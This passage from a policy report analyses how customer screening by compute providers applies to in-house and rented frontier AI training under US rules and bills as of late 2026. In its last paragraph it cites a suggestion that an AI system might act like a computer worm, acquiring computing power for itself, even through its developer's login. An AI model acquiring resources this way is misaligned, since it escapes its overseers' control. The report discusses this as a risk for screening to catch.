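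Chips can also stop being covered by customer screening even if they stay in place. SpaceX told investors that its arrangement with Anthropic still lets it take capacity back for its own projects. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended the lease and used the chips for Grok, customer screening would no longer cover them.

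The same thing happens when a compute provider buys its customer. Cursor was an outside company when it signed its agreement in April 2026, and SpaceX later bought it. Any training that Cursor did at Colossus then went from rented to in-house, possibly with the same engineers and chips. A regulator relying on customer records would have lost track of Cursor just as it became part of a frontier developer.

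Lawmakers might try to fix this by requiring every provider to report its own training. That would bring in SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta for as long as it had no tenants. Zuckerberg has said that Meta hasn't sold capacity because it expects to use it all, and that it could sell some if it has built too much. Whether the government heard about a Muse training run would then depend on whether Meta had overestimated its need for chips, which is a poor reason to treat Meta differently from SpaceX.

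Even if Meta started a cloud business, it might not count as a provider for customer screening. If it sold only access to finished models, customers could send requests and get answers but could not train a frontier model of their own on Meta's chips. A rule limited to infrastructure as a service would probably not cover that business. If Meta instead rented out raw computing power, a single large tenant could be enough to make it a provider.

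An official should therefore date any classification of these companies and recheck it when they publish quarterly accounts or announce a large lease. A useful record for each site would show how many chips each user had and when, counting the owner's own AI lab as a user.

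## Testing whether a screening rule covers an in-house run

Whether having tenants makes SpaceX a "provider" depends on the wording of the law. Whether a rule covers any of the other training runs described so far also depends on its wording. To find out, an official has to answer five questions about the rule's text.

1. Who has the duty to screen or report?
2. Who counts as a customer?
3. Does the customer have to be foreign, and if so, from where?
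4. How much compute triggers the duty?
5. Where do the machines have to be?

A rule covers a run only if the run meets all five conditions, so a single "no" excludes it. The remaining questions are still worth answering, because a run may fail more than one condition. Suppose an in-house run in Texas falls outside a rule because there is no customer, and also because everyone involved is American. Widening the definition of "customer" would not be enough to bring that run under the rule.

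Four American measures come close to customer screening for AI. As of early December 2026, only the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips was in force. The others are a regulation Commerce proposed in 2024 and two bills in Congress.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American IaaS companies identify their foreign customers and report foreign training runs to the government. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump's, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's, from October 2023, dealt with AI and also required developers and cluster owners to report directly to the government.

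Tim Fist described the proposal in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* shortly after it came out. Each provider would have to run a "customer identification program", much like a bank's, and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have to report, within 15 days, any transaction it knew of, by or for a foreign person, that could result in the training of a large model with dangerous capabilities. The report would identify the foreign person and give the compute, the expected start and end dates, and the security around the model's parameters.

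Commerce did not set a compute threshold. The only number in its definition was "at least tens of billions of parameters", which Fist found oddly vague, and which a provider cannot determine from a customer's bill. He thought billing data would still reveal a lot, because a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not running an ordinary website. Commerce could also order providers to cut off a customer or a whole country, but only over malicious cyber activity, so training a large model would lead only to a report.

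Fist's worry about trade secrets applies to the companies in this report, because the provider would have to collect information on how the customer trains its model, and the provider is often a competitor. He gave the example of a French lab that might not want its American cloud supplier to track what it was building. He also doubted that identity checks would stop a determined customer, since anyone who can afford a frontier run can also pay for fake documents and shell companies.

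Commerce had not finalised the proposal by December 2024, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) suggested that it might update the text by the end of the year. A month later Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order that supports the identity checks. Commerce seems never to have imposed those checks. The best sign of this is that members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2026 to make it do so. An official should treat the 2024 text as having no legal force unless a final version appears in the Federal Register.

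### The two bills

That bill is the Cloud Security Act, introduced by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, gives the introduction date as 26 June, but the official record, U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), lists the bill as H.R. 9546 and gives the date as 30 June.

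A draft of the bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would direct Commerce to make US IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. If a customer had ties to a "specified foreign entity", the provider would pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to the section's heading, the purpose is to find out whether such entities use US data centres to train AI models. The clause sets no compute threshold, and the summary in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) mentions none. Read literally, the duty to verify would therefore apply to a foreign customer who rented one server.

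The Remote Access Security Act has got further, passing the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It addresses a limit on the powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which for nearly twenty years had held that selling computing power is not an export because the customer never receives a chip or any software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through internet or cloud services.

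According to Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, the definition in the Senate version applies not to all foreigners but only to a "foreign person of concern" who uses controlled items over the cloud while outside the United States. The term covers certain countries, as well as entities and people subject to their governments.

It is less clear where the machines must be for the bill to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as covering compute hosted in the United States. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says the bill targets Chinese firms that rent from overseas data centres. Both could be right, since the definition seems to depend on where the user is.

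The bill would give Commerce a power, but nobody would have to screen customers until Commerce used it. Supporters expect Commerce to use it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that closing the loophole requires know-your-customer controls at cloud providers.

Neither bill was law in early December 2026, and both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put tighter chip controls into the year-end defence bill. That bill is the most likely way for the Remote Access Security Act to pass in time.

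### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced its interim final rule on 15 November without waiting for Congress, filed it for public inspection the next day, and put it into effect on 19 November. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still taking comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where other documents would use "AI", because of a recent executive order on terminology.

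The rule builds on a control in force since November 2023, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, even if the company is elsewhere. BIS repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China.

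Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US government's list of countries under its arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

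The duty also falls on whoever has the chips after export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes data centre operators that had no part in importing them, and that American operators abroad get no exemption. A foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit therefore needs a licence, even if it installed the chips years ago. Exporters who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty.

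### What 12 million TPP means in chips

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's speed in US export rules. It is roughly the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which you get by rounding the H100's TPP to 16,000.

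A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 chips, each faster than an H100. At a third of full speed, the 760 H100s would take about 15 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and almost 13 years to reach 10^26.

TPP measures the speed of the chips a customer can use, so the provider doesn't have to estimate the total FLOP in any training run. It also doesn't need to tell training from inference, because BIS wants to control both. It does have to add up the right chips, because only the compute available to the listed companies counts. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese firm and stay below the limit. Renting 200 to each of five Chinese firms would probably exceed the limit, since WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that such companies receive at a site.

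BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so splitting chips between them does not lower the total. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool of computing power.

### The questions an exporter has to ask

Because exporters have to obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, the November rule makes customer screening a condition of selling chips. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the points that matter:

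- who signed the contract, and who actually benefits from the computing;
- where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters;
- whether a go-between is providing compute or training a model for a restricted company;
- whether the customer's capacity is spread across connected sites;
- whether the use of the chips has changed since installation.

BIS also expects the data centre to check whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer, which is a wider question than where the parent company is based. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may read "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, so a company headquartered in Singapore with a controlling shareholder in Shanghai is a risky customer.

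The go-between question is the one that could affect an American AI developer. In its preamble, BIS includes a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a start-up in Japan rented 1,000 H100s in Thailand to train a model for a firm in Beijing, the supplier could need a licence even though no Chinese company logged in.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to answer and the supplier cannot resolve this, the refusal counts as "knowledge" of a restricted use, which triggers the licence requirement. "Knowledge" also includes being aware that something is highly probable.

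These questions are all about the data centre operator's customers. A company's in-house AI lab is not normally a customer, so the questions don't cover the operator's own use of its chips.

### The deadline and the older rule

Data centres that already served the listed companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they risk "future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition this licence would lift.

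BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. It says the 2023 control already applied where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The claims matter for small sites because the 50% test has no minimum number of chips.

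The one exception is for computing used only to run "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates new content does not qualify.

Separately, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must identify the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

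### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the country. The repeal changed little in practice, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and never did.

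The Diffusion Rule would have affected some in-house training. An American company shipping chips to its own overseas data centre would have needed a licence or an exception. The rule would also have controlled exports of advanced models' parameters, regardless of who owned the machines that trained them. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders covered more than twice as much compute as the new limit of 12 million TPP. The new rule is stricter about Chinese customers but applies much less to anyone else.

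The rule is also open to legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale doubts that current law clearly supports the whole rule. The weakest part is probably the duty on operators who already have the chips, because nobody exports anything when such an operator accepts a new customer.

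The table sets out how the four measures answer the five questions.

| | 2024 Commerce proposal | Cloud Security Act | Remote Access Security Act | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | Proposal, apparently abandoned | Bill in the House | Bill, passed by the House only | In force since 19 November |
| Who has the duty | US IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | US IaaS providers | Nobody until Commerce writes rules | Chip exporters, and whoever holds the chips abroad |
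| Who is the customer | Whoever uses the service, or the person they act for | Whoever buys IaaS | Whoever uses a cloud infrastructure service | Whoever gets remote access, directly or through a go-between |
| Must it be foreign | Yes, any country | Yes, any country; reports only on specified entities | Yes, and "of concern" | Yes, with headquarters or parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 |
| Compute trigger | No amount; tens of billions of parameters | None stated | None stated | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
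| Where the machines are | Anywhere, if a US provider or its reseller supplies them | The United States | Unclear | Outside the United States |

### Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs in the United States

Google sells IaaS, so it has a duty under the 2024 proposal and the Cloud Security Act. That duty does not extend to its in-house run, because Google is not its own customer and is not foreign. The Remote Access Security Act does not cover the run because no foreign person of concern is using the machines. The November rule does not cover it either, because the chips have not left the country and no listed company has access to them. Google easily exceeds 12 million TPP, but that does not bring the run under any of these rules.

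Even if Congress declared that a company's AI lab counts as a customer of its cloud division, none of the four measures would cover a run by Google's American lab, because that customer would be American.

### Google's British subsidiary uses the parent's machines in the United States

A company formed under British law is a foreign person, even if an American company owns all of it. The British subsidiary is a realistic case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Microsoft similarly names an Irish subsidiary as the developer of its MAI-Image-2 model.

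The 2024 proposal comes closest to covering this run. Google is a US provider, the subsidiary is foreign, and a frontier model has far more than tens of billions of parameters. Coverage then depends on whether the subsidiary is a customer of an IaaS service, which a lawyer could argue either way. The 2021 order defines IaaS as something a company offers to a consumer, and a cluster that Google reserves for its own staff arguably isn't offered to one. But the proposal covered training "for" or "on behalf of" a foreign person, and a subsidiary with an ordinary Google Cloud account would look much like any other customer.

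If the rule covers the run, Google has to report its own subsidiary's run to Commerce. Google could probably avoid this by naming the American parent as the developer, without changing the engineers or the chips. Under the Cloud Security Act, Google might have to verify the subsidiary's identity, but it would have nothing to send to the intelligence agencies because the subsidiary is not a specified foreign entity. The Remote Access Security Act does not cover the run, at least under the Senate's definition, because a British company with an American parent is not a person of concern. The November rule excludes it on both nationality and location.

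### Anthropic rents Google's TPUs

Customer screening was meant for rented runs like this one, but all four American measures leave it out, because Anthropic is American.

As the texts stand, the government learns very little more about an American developer when it rents computers than when it uses its own. Google has commercial records on Anthropic, but nobody has required it to verify who owns Anthropic or to report Anthropic's training. The difference between rented and in-house training would matter legally only if the United States adopted a rule that covered domestic customers.

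The data centre's location could change this slightly. If Google served Anthropic from a data centre in Asia, a chip supplier would have to ask about that data centre's customers, and Anthropic could appear in the answers. The licence requirement would apply only if a listed company was behind the run, for example if Anthropic was training a model for a Chinese customer.

### A Chinese firm rents chips in Malaysia

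The November rule is aimed at this case. Suppose a firm headquartered in Shenzhen rents 2,000 H100s from a data centre near Kuala Lumpur to train a language model. The run meets every condition because the firm is a remote customer, its headquarters are in a listed country, the machines are outside the United States, and 2,000 H100s come to about 32 million TPP. An exporter that knows of the arrangement needs a licence before shipping the chips. If the chips are already there, the data centre needs a licence to continue.

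If the firm rented 500 H100s, it would not meet the compute threshold, because those chips total only about 8 million TPP. But if they made up more than half of the data centre's compute, BIS would say that the 2023 control already applied. Because the data centre is in Malaysia, it would also need a licence for new chips unless it had an American parent.

The 2024 proposal would cover the run only if the Malaysian data centre belonged to an American cloud company or resold its services. According to Reuters, the Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate the run. The Cloud Security Act probably doesn't cover it, because that bill is about data centres in the United States.

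The results reverse if the same firm uses a data centre in Virginia. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as applying to non-US data centres, so it would not cover this run. The Cloud Security Act and the 2024 proposal would cover it, but neither is law. Oddly, a Chinese company renting American chips faces a stricter rule in Malaysia than in the United States.

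If the Shenzhen firm bought chips and installed them in its own Malaysian data centre, it would be training in-house. It would have no cloud provider, but the seller of the chips would need a licence under the 2023 control. American law therefore covers in-house training by Chinese companies when they buy the hardware. It has no similar control over an American company that buys chips to use in the United States.

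BIS has also used that point of sale to impose screening. Under a rule it published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a licence to send certain advanced chips to China depends on the buyer using "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The buyer checks outsiders who want to use its chips but has no reason to screen its own engineers.

### Meta trains on its own site

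Meta's run in Ohio fails the first question because Meta does not sell IaaS, so Meta has no duty under the 2024 proposal or the Cloud Security Act. The run also has no customer, foreign or otherwise, and the November rule does not apply to a data centre in Ohio. Google's in-house run passed the first question because Google has a cloud business, but it failed the second. If Meta starts renting out raw computing power, its own runs will fail at the second question too.

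BIS would learn more about a cluster abroad than about one in the United States. If Meta installed Nvidia chips in Singapore, the licence requirement for that country would not apply, because Meta is American, but Nvidia would have to send BIS the monthly report with the number of chips and their TPP. BIS would then know roughly how large the cluster was, but not that Meta was training a model on it. For a cluster in Ohio, the rule would not require even a chip count.

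## What a customer check can do when the provider and the developer are one company

None of the four American measures covers an in-house training run. Congress could write one that does, for instance by treating Google's AI lab as a customer of Google's data centres, but Google would then have to check itself.

Heim and colleagues want rules on compute providers to apply when the provider and the developer are one company. They count a company like Meta, which supplies computing power mainly to itself, as a provider, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. But they accept that self-checking weakens two of the four roles they give providers, verification and enforcement. It weakens the other two, security and record keeping, much less.

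### Security and records

In the security role, a provider protects the developer's work from theft, above all the model's parameters. When a developer rents computers, the provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and defends the network, while the developer secures its own accounts, staff and data. A company that trains in-house does all of this itself. It has an obvious reason to do it well because it owns the parameters, as Google owns Gemini's.

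That reason may not be enough. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that good security by both provider and customer would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers working for a government. If a foreign government stole a dangerous model, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company. They therefore suggest stronger security standards for data centres that can train frontier models, noting that American rules already require precautions at data centres holding health or defence data. Such a standard applies to the site, so it would work equally well for rented and in-house training runs.

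The provider can also still keep records. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, and they record how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between servers to help keep the machines running. A company that trains in-house may not bill its own lab, but it still has to schedule jobs, find failing machines and decide who gets the chips. If one of its models caused serious harm, investigators could probably use these records to work out which team trained it and when.

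When a developer trains a model on its own computers, no second company has a reason to object if the usage records are wrong. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, Amazon loses money if the chip-hour count is too low, and Anthropic loses money if it is too high. Heim and colleagues rate billing data as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, but that is because the provider measures the usage. In an in-house run, the company that might want a lower number does the measuring itself. It can also decide how long to keep the records, unless a law sets a minimum period.

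### Verification and enforcement

A provider verifies a run by comparing the developer's claims with its own measurements. Suppose a law requires developers to report any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a customer says it used its chips to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that claim.

A cloud company has to detect a big training run without seeing the customer's code or data, which it normally promises not to inspect. It can look for tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate, regular traffic between servers and little traffic with the internet. Researchers who tried this on more than 3,000 jobs identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake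 means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

When the provider is also the developer, the technical problem mostly goes away. Google can read its own code, list its training data and see which safety tests its staff ran, so it could report on a Gemini run in much more detail than Amazon could on one of Anthropic's. But an official would have only Google's word for it. Data centre staff who compared the lab's figures with their own might catch honest mistakes, such as the lab forgetting to count a run it had restarted. They would be unlikely to expose a false figure that senior management wanted to report.

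Enforcement has a similar problem. A provider can withhold chips until a developer proves that it has met its legal duties, slow down a suspicious job, or end the customer's access. Google's data centre managers can do all of this to Google's own lab, but the company could overrule them. A regulator with the right powers could order Google to stop a run, but it would first have to find out about the run.

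### What a separate supplier adds

The most useful thing a separate supplier adds is a second set of records. For example, SpaceX's prospectus gave the original price of its lease to Anthropic, and Anthropic's listing documents gave the enlarged total, so an analyst can compare the two companies' disclosures. To hide a training run at Colossus, Anthropic would need SpaceX to lie too, or at least keep quiet. But for the chips that train Grok, SpaceX's account is the only one.

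Officials can use these records without a screening law. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The companies supplied it until September, including internal documents from both sides of the same deals. FTC staff drew on these documents in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

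A provider also wants to avoid blame if a customer does something illegal or dangerous, but how strong this motive is depends on the law. American providers currently have no legal duty to screen American developers, so they would mainly risk bad publicity. Even a legal duty achieves little without penalties, as was the case with American banks before 1985. Heim and colleagues therefore want the government to inspect providers through spot checks and investigations.

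In principle, a supplier's power to refuse service is strong. A developer that lost its only supplier in the middle of a training run would be in serious trouble, because moving to another cloud can be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that it was still moving 17 months later.

But without a legal order behind it, a refusal is the weakest part of what a supplier adds. Refusing costs the supplier money too, and SpaceX would not lightly give up Anthropic's rent. Anthropic also uses Amazon and Google, so one supplier's refusal might only delay the company. A supplier that cut off a customer on its own initiative could also be breaking its contract. In 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, no American law explicitly required a provider to stop even a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

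### When the supplier is also an investor

A supplier is less independent if it profits from its customer's success. According to publicly reported figures compiled by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' clouds. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it.

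The partnerships also gave the cloud companies some influence, though less than an owner would have. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

Heim and colleagues group close partners like these with companies that supply their own computing power. They argue that in both cases the provider and the developer gain from rapid progress in AI, which gives them an unusually strong reason to agree on a false report.

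A training run on computers rented from an investor seems easier to check than an in-house run, although harder than one on the machines of a supplier with no stake in the developer. An investor may be slow to report its customer or cut it off, but Amazon and Anthropic, for example, still have separate accounts, managers and lawyers, and a false report would need people in both companies to go along with it. Their interests also diverge, because Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's and would still have the chips if Anthropic failed. One cloud company noted in internal documents that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

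These ties also change quickly. Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in September 2024, when the FTC's company documents end, but it no longer is.

When the provider is the developer or its close partner, Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly direct inspections. In the longer term they suggest "prudential" rules, a banking term for rules on how a financial institution runs itself. They compare this to the problem financial regulators face when a corporation runs its own bank. The comparison makes sense, because a bank that lends to its parent has to judge whether its owner is a good risk. But Heim and colleagues do not explain which banking rules to copy.

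Bank regulators can also make a firm's charter depend on following the rules, because an American firm cannot take federally insured deposits without one. A company needs no equivalent licence to fill its own American data centre with accelerators. Heim and colleagues suggest creating one, or making access to the newest chips depend on compliance. The second option would have less effect on Google, which designs its own TPUs.

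### What a cloud company learns about its rivals

Screening also creates a conflict when the customer is a rival. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all develop models and rent machines to other AI developers, so a duty to check those customers partly requires them to collect information about competitors.

If Anthropic were training on Google's TPUs, Google could see from the running total of FLOP that Egan and Heim's scheme requires that a very large run had begun, and could use the pace to estimate when it might end. Google could then estimate the size of Anthropic's next model and guess roughly when it would come out.

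Google would already know most of this information from its billing records. Screening would add details such as the customer's stated purpose or, under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the expected dates of a foreign customer's training run.

Cloud companies find this kind of information valuable. According to documents that FTC staff reviewed, at least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One described its partnership as "a multi-year crystal ball" into what AI companies would need from data centres. Much of this information came through the partnership agreements, so an ordinary customer might reveal less. But staff noted that cloud companies can also learn about AI customers by monitoring their usage.

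The risk grows if providers share information to catch training runs split among them, as Egan and Heim wanted. The companies sharing information about Anthropic would include Google, Amazon and SpaceX, each of which trains competing models. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing details of training runs could raise antitrust problems.

Providers may also have less need to share their totals with each other than it seems. Heim and colleagues point out that each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of the next model's training below it, and fewer than that have enough chips. Splitting a run that is only slightly over the threshold would be much easier. In those cases, providers could send their totals to the government instead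 of to each other.

Companies that train in-house have an advantage. Google can see how many TPUs Anthropic is using, but Anthropic can't see how much computing Google uses to train Gemini. If the United States extended screening to American customers without addressing in-house runs, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to reveal more to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with no equivalent disclosure required from those companies. A domestic screening rule should also correct this imbalance.

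### What competition authorities have done about it

FTC staff described the providers' access to sensitive information as something to watch, but did not accuse any company of breaking the law. They stressed that their study covered only three partnerships. Lawyers disagreed about how the FTC would act under the Trump administration. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* predicted closer scrutiny, because the Republican commissioners also favoured tougher enforcement against big technology companies. By August 2025, Weber and Levesque (2025), two lawyers at another firm, thought the administration's emphasis on AI innovation and dominance was shifting the agency's priorities elsewhere.

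In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its *Cloud services market investigation* by recommending that it consider Microsoft and Amazon for "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on how they run their cloud businesses. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*, the CMA thought AI's influence on cloud competition was still limited but expected it to grow because cloud companies and AI developers have close ties.

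In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open those cloud investigations for now, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* explains. It instead accepted voluntary commitments, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes as covering interoperability and egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. The commitments may help an unhappy developer leave its supplier, but they do not appear to restrict what the supplier does with information about the developer's usage.

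### Keeping a rival's training runs confidential

One safeguard is to collect and share less customer information. Heim and colleagues propose that providers work from usage data without examining the customer's code or training data. Providers would not share detailed records unless an investigation required them, and could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects the customer from the government but does little to protect the customer from the provider, which still holds the records.

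Another possibility is confidential computing, which uses a protected area of a chip to hide the customer's code and data from the company that runs the machine. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. A developer might use it to prove directly to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered these methods promising but not yet fully tested in commercial use. Confidential computing would not hide how many chips the customer had rented or for how long, which a rival would need to estimate the size and timing of a run.

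To protect that information, a rule could bar a provider's cloud staff from sharing it with the provider's own AI lab, and penalise any breach. It is unclear how well the companies separate these teams now. In a blog post on their study, FTC staff suggested future research on how cloud companies share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. Strict separation would also make Google's records of its own lab slightly more credible, because the staff who count the chips would be less involved with those who train the models.

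Before releasing the chips for a run, a provider could also ask for proof that the developer has told the government about it, as Heim and colleagues suggest. If Amazon did this, the government would get the details from Anthropic, and Amazon would learn little about Anthropic beyond what it needs for billing. Google could notify the government before an in-house run too, but no outside supplier would withhold the chips if it didn't.

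## Deciding whether a well-known domestic developer needs screening at all

Officials already know who Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are, so checking their identities would reveal very little. People who still want to screen them mostly want to know what the companies are training. The lack of screening for in-house training therefore matters only if screening such well-known companies is worthwhile.

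### The case for leaving them alone

Customer checks are meant to find people who hide their identities, such as money launderers behind shell companies or the foreign hackers targeted by Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, describes what a provider would have to collect on each foreign account, including the holder's name, address, email and phone number, the credit card or cryptocurrency wallet used to pay, and the IP address, date and time of every login (CDT, 2024). Such a file could help investigators trace a hacker. They would learn little from a file on OpenAI, which would contain the address of a well-known office and many staff logins.

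The training reports that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed also covered only foreign customers, and some researchers would keep screening that narrow or make it narrower. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) recommends that Congress tell Commerce to finish the rule for foreign customers but remove the training reports from it. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted Commerce to start with the identity checks and delay the training reports until allied governments had agreed to similar ones. They also complained that Commerce had never explained why it wanted to monitor training. Neither plan would require suppliers to check American developers.

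The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centres and cloud providers, opposed the whole proposal. To identify its foreign customers, a provider would in practice have to check its American customers too. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition pointed to a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. It also quoted a 2023 report by the president's telecommunications security advisers, who thought that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

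These objections are strong against a rule for everybody who rents a server, but much weaker against one for the few companies that can train a frontier model. If five developers each went through a review with four suppliers, at the highest price in the survey, the total would be $90,000. A 210-day delay might be more annoying than the fee, since it is more than five times as long as Microsoft spent pre-training MAI-Base-2. But a supplier could do most of the work once, while the two companies are still negotiating their contract.

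The coalition's legal objection is harder to answer. Commerce relied on a law about international economic emergencies, and the coalition doubts that this law lets the department regulate dealings entirely among Americans. Egan and Heim also thought that covering in-house use would probably need new authority, which they suggested the president could provide by executive order. If the coalition is right, an executive order based on the same law wouldn't be enough, and Congress would have to act.

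### What a familiar name leaves out

An official can know that Anthropic exists without knowing when it will start its next big training run, how large the run will be or who will use the result. Heim and colleagues argue for screening American developers on roughly these grounds. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their own frontier runs but included no method of verifying the reports. Suppliers could collect information for officials to compare with the developers' reports.

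Officials would regularly learn something new from the screening of a company they already know only if regulators required a report whenever a customer undertook a large training run. Heim and colleagues leave room for such a rule. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, cloud providers would not routinely send the government their records on an ordinary American developer.

Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in support of screening domestic developers. When Microsoft called for know-your-customer rules in 2023, it would have been the company checking OpenAI. Microsoft now also trains frontier-scale models, and a rule on rented computers would not cover any that it trains on its own computers.

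The list of famous developers also goes out of date. An official who wrote one in August 2025, when Microsoft's first model ranked 13th on LMArena, could reasonably have left Microsoft off. Egan and Heim saw usage records as a way to keep such a list current, because the customers using the most compute are likely to be working at the frontier. But a newcomer that bought its own machines would not appear in any cloud company's records.

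A familiar company may also be training a model for somebody else. This is why exporters have to ask about go-betweens under the November 2026 chip rule, and why Egan and Heim wanted providers to look into anyone who sublets compute from a customer. They also suggest that an AI system might behave like a computer worm and try to obtain computing power for itself. They want providers to make sure that a real legal entity stands behind each account. That check would not catch an AI system using its developer's own login, which only monitoring the account's activity could reveal.

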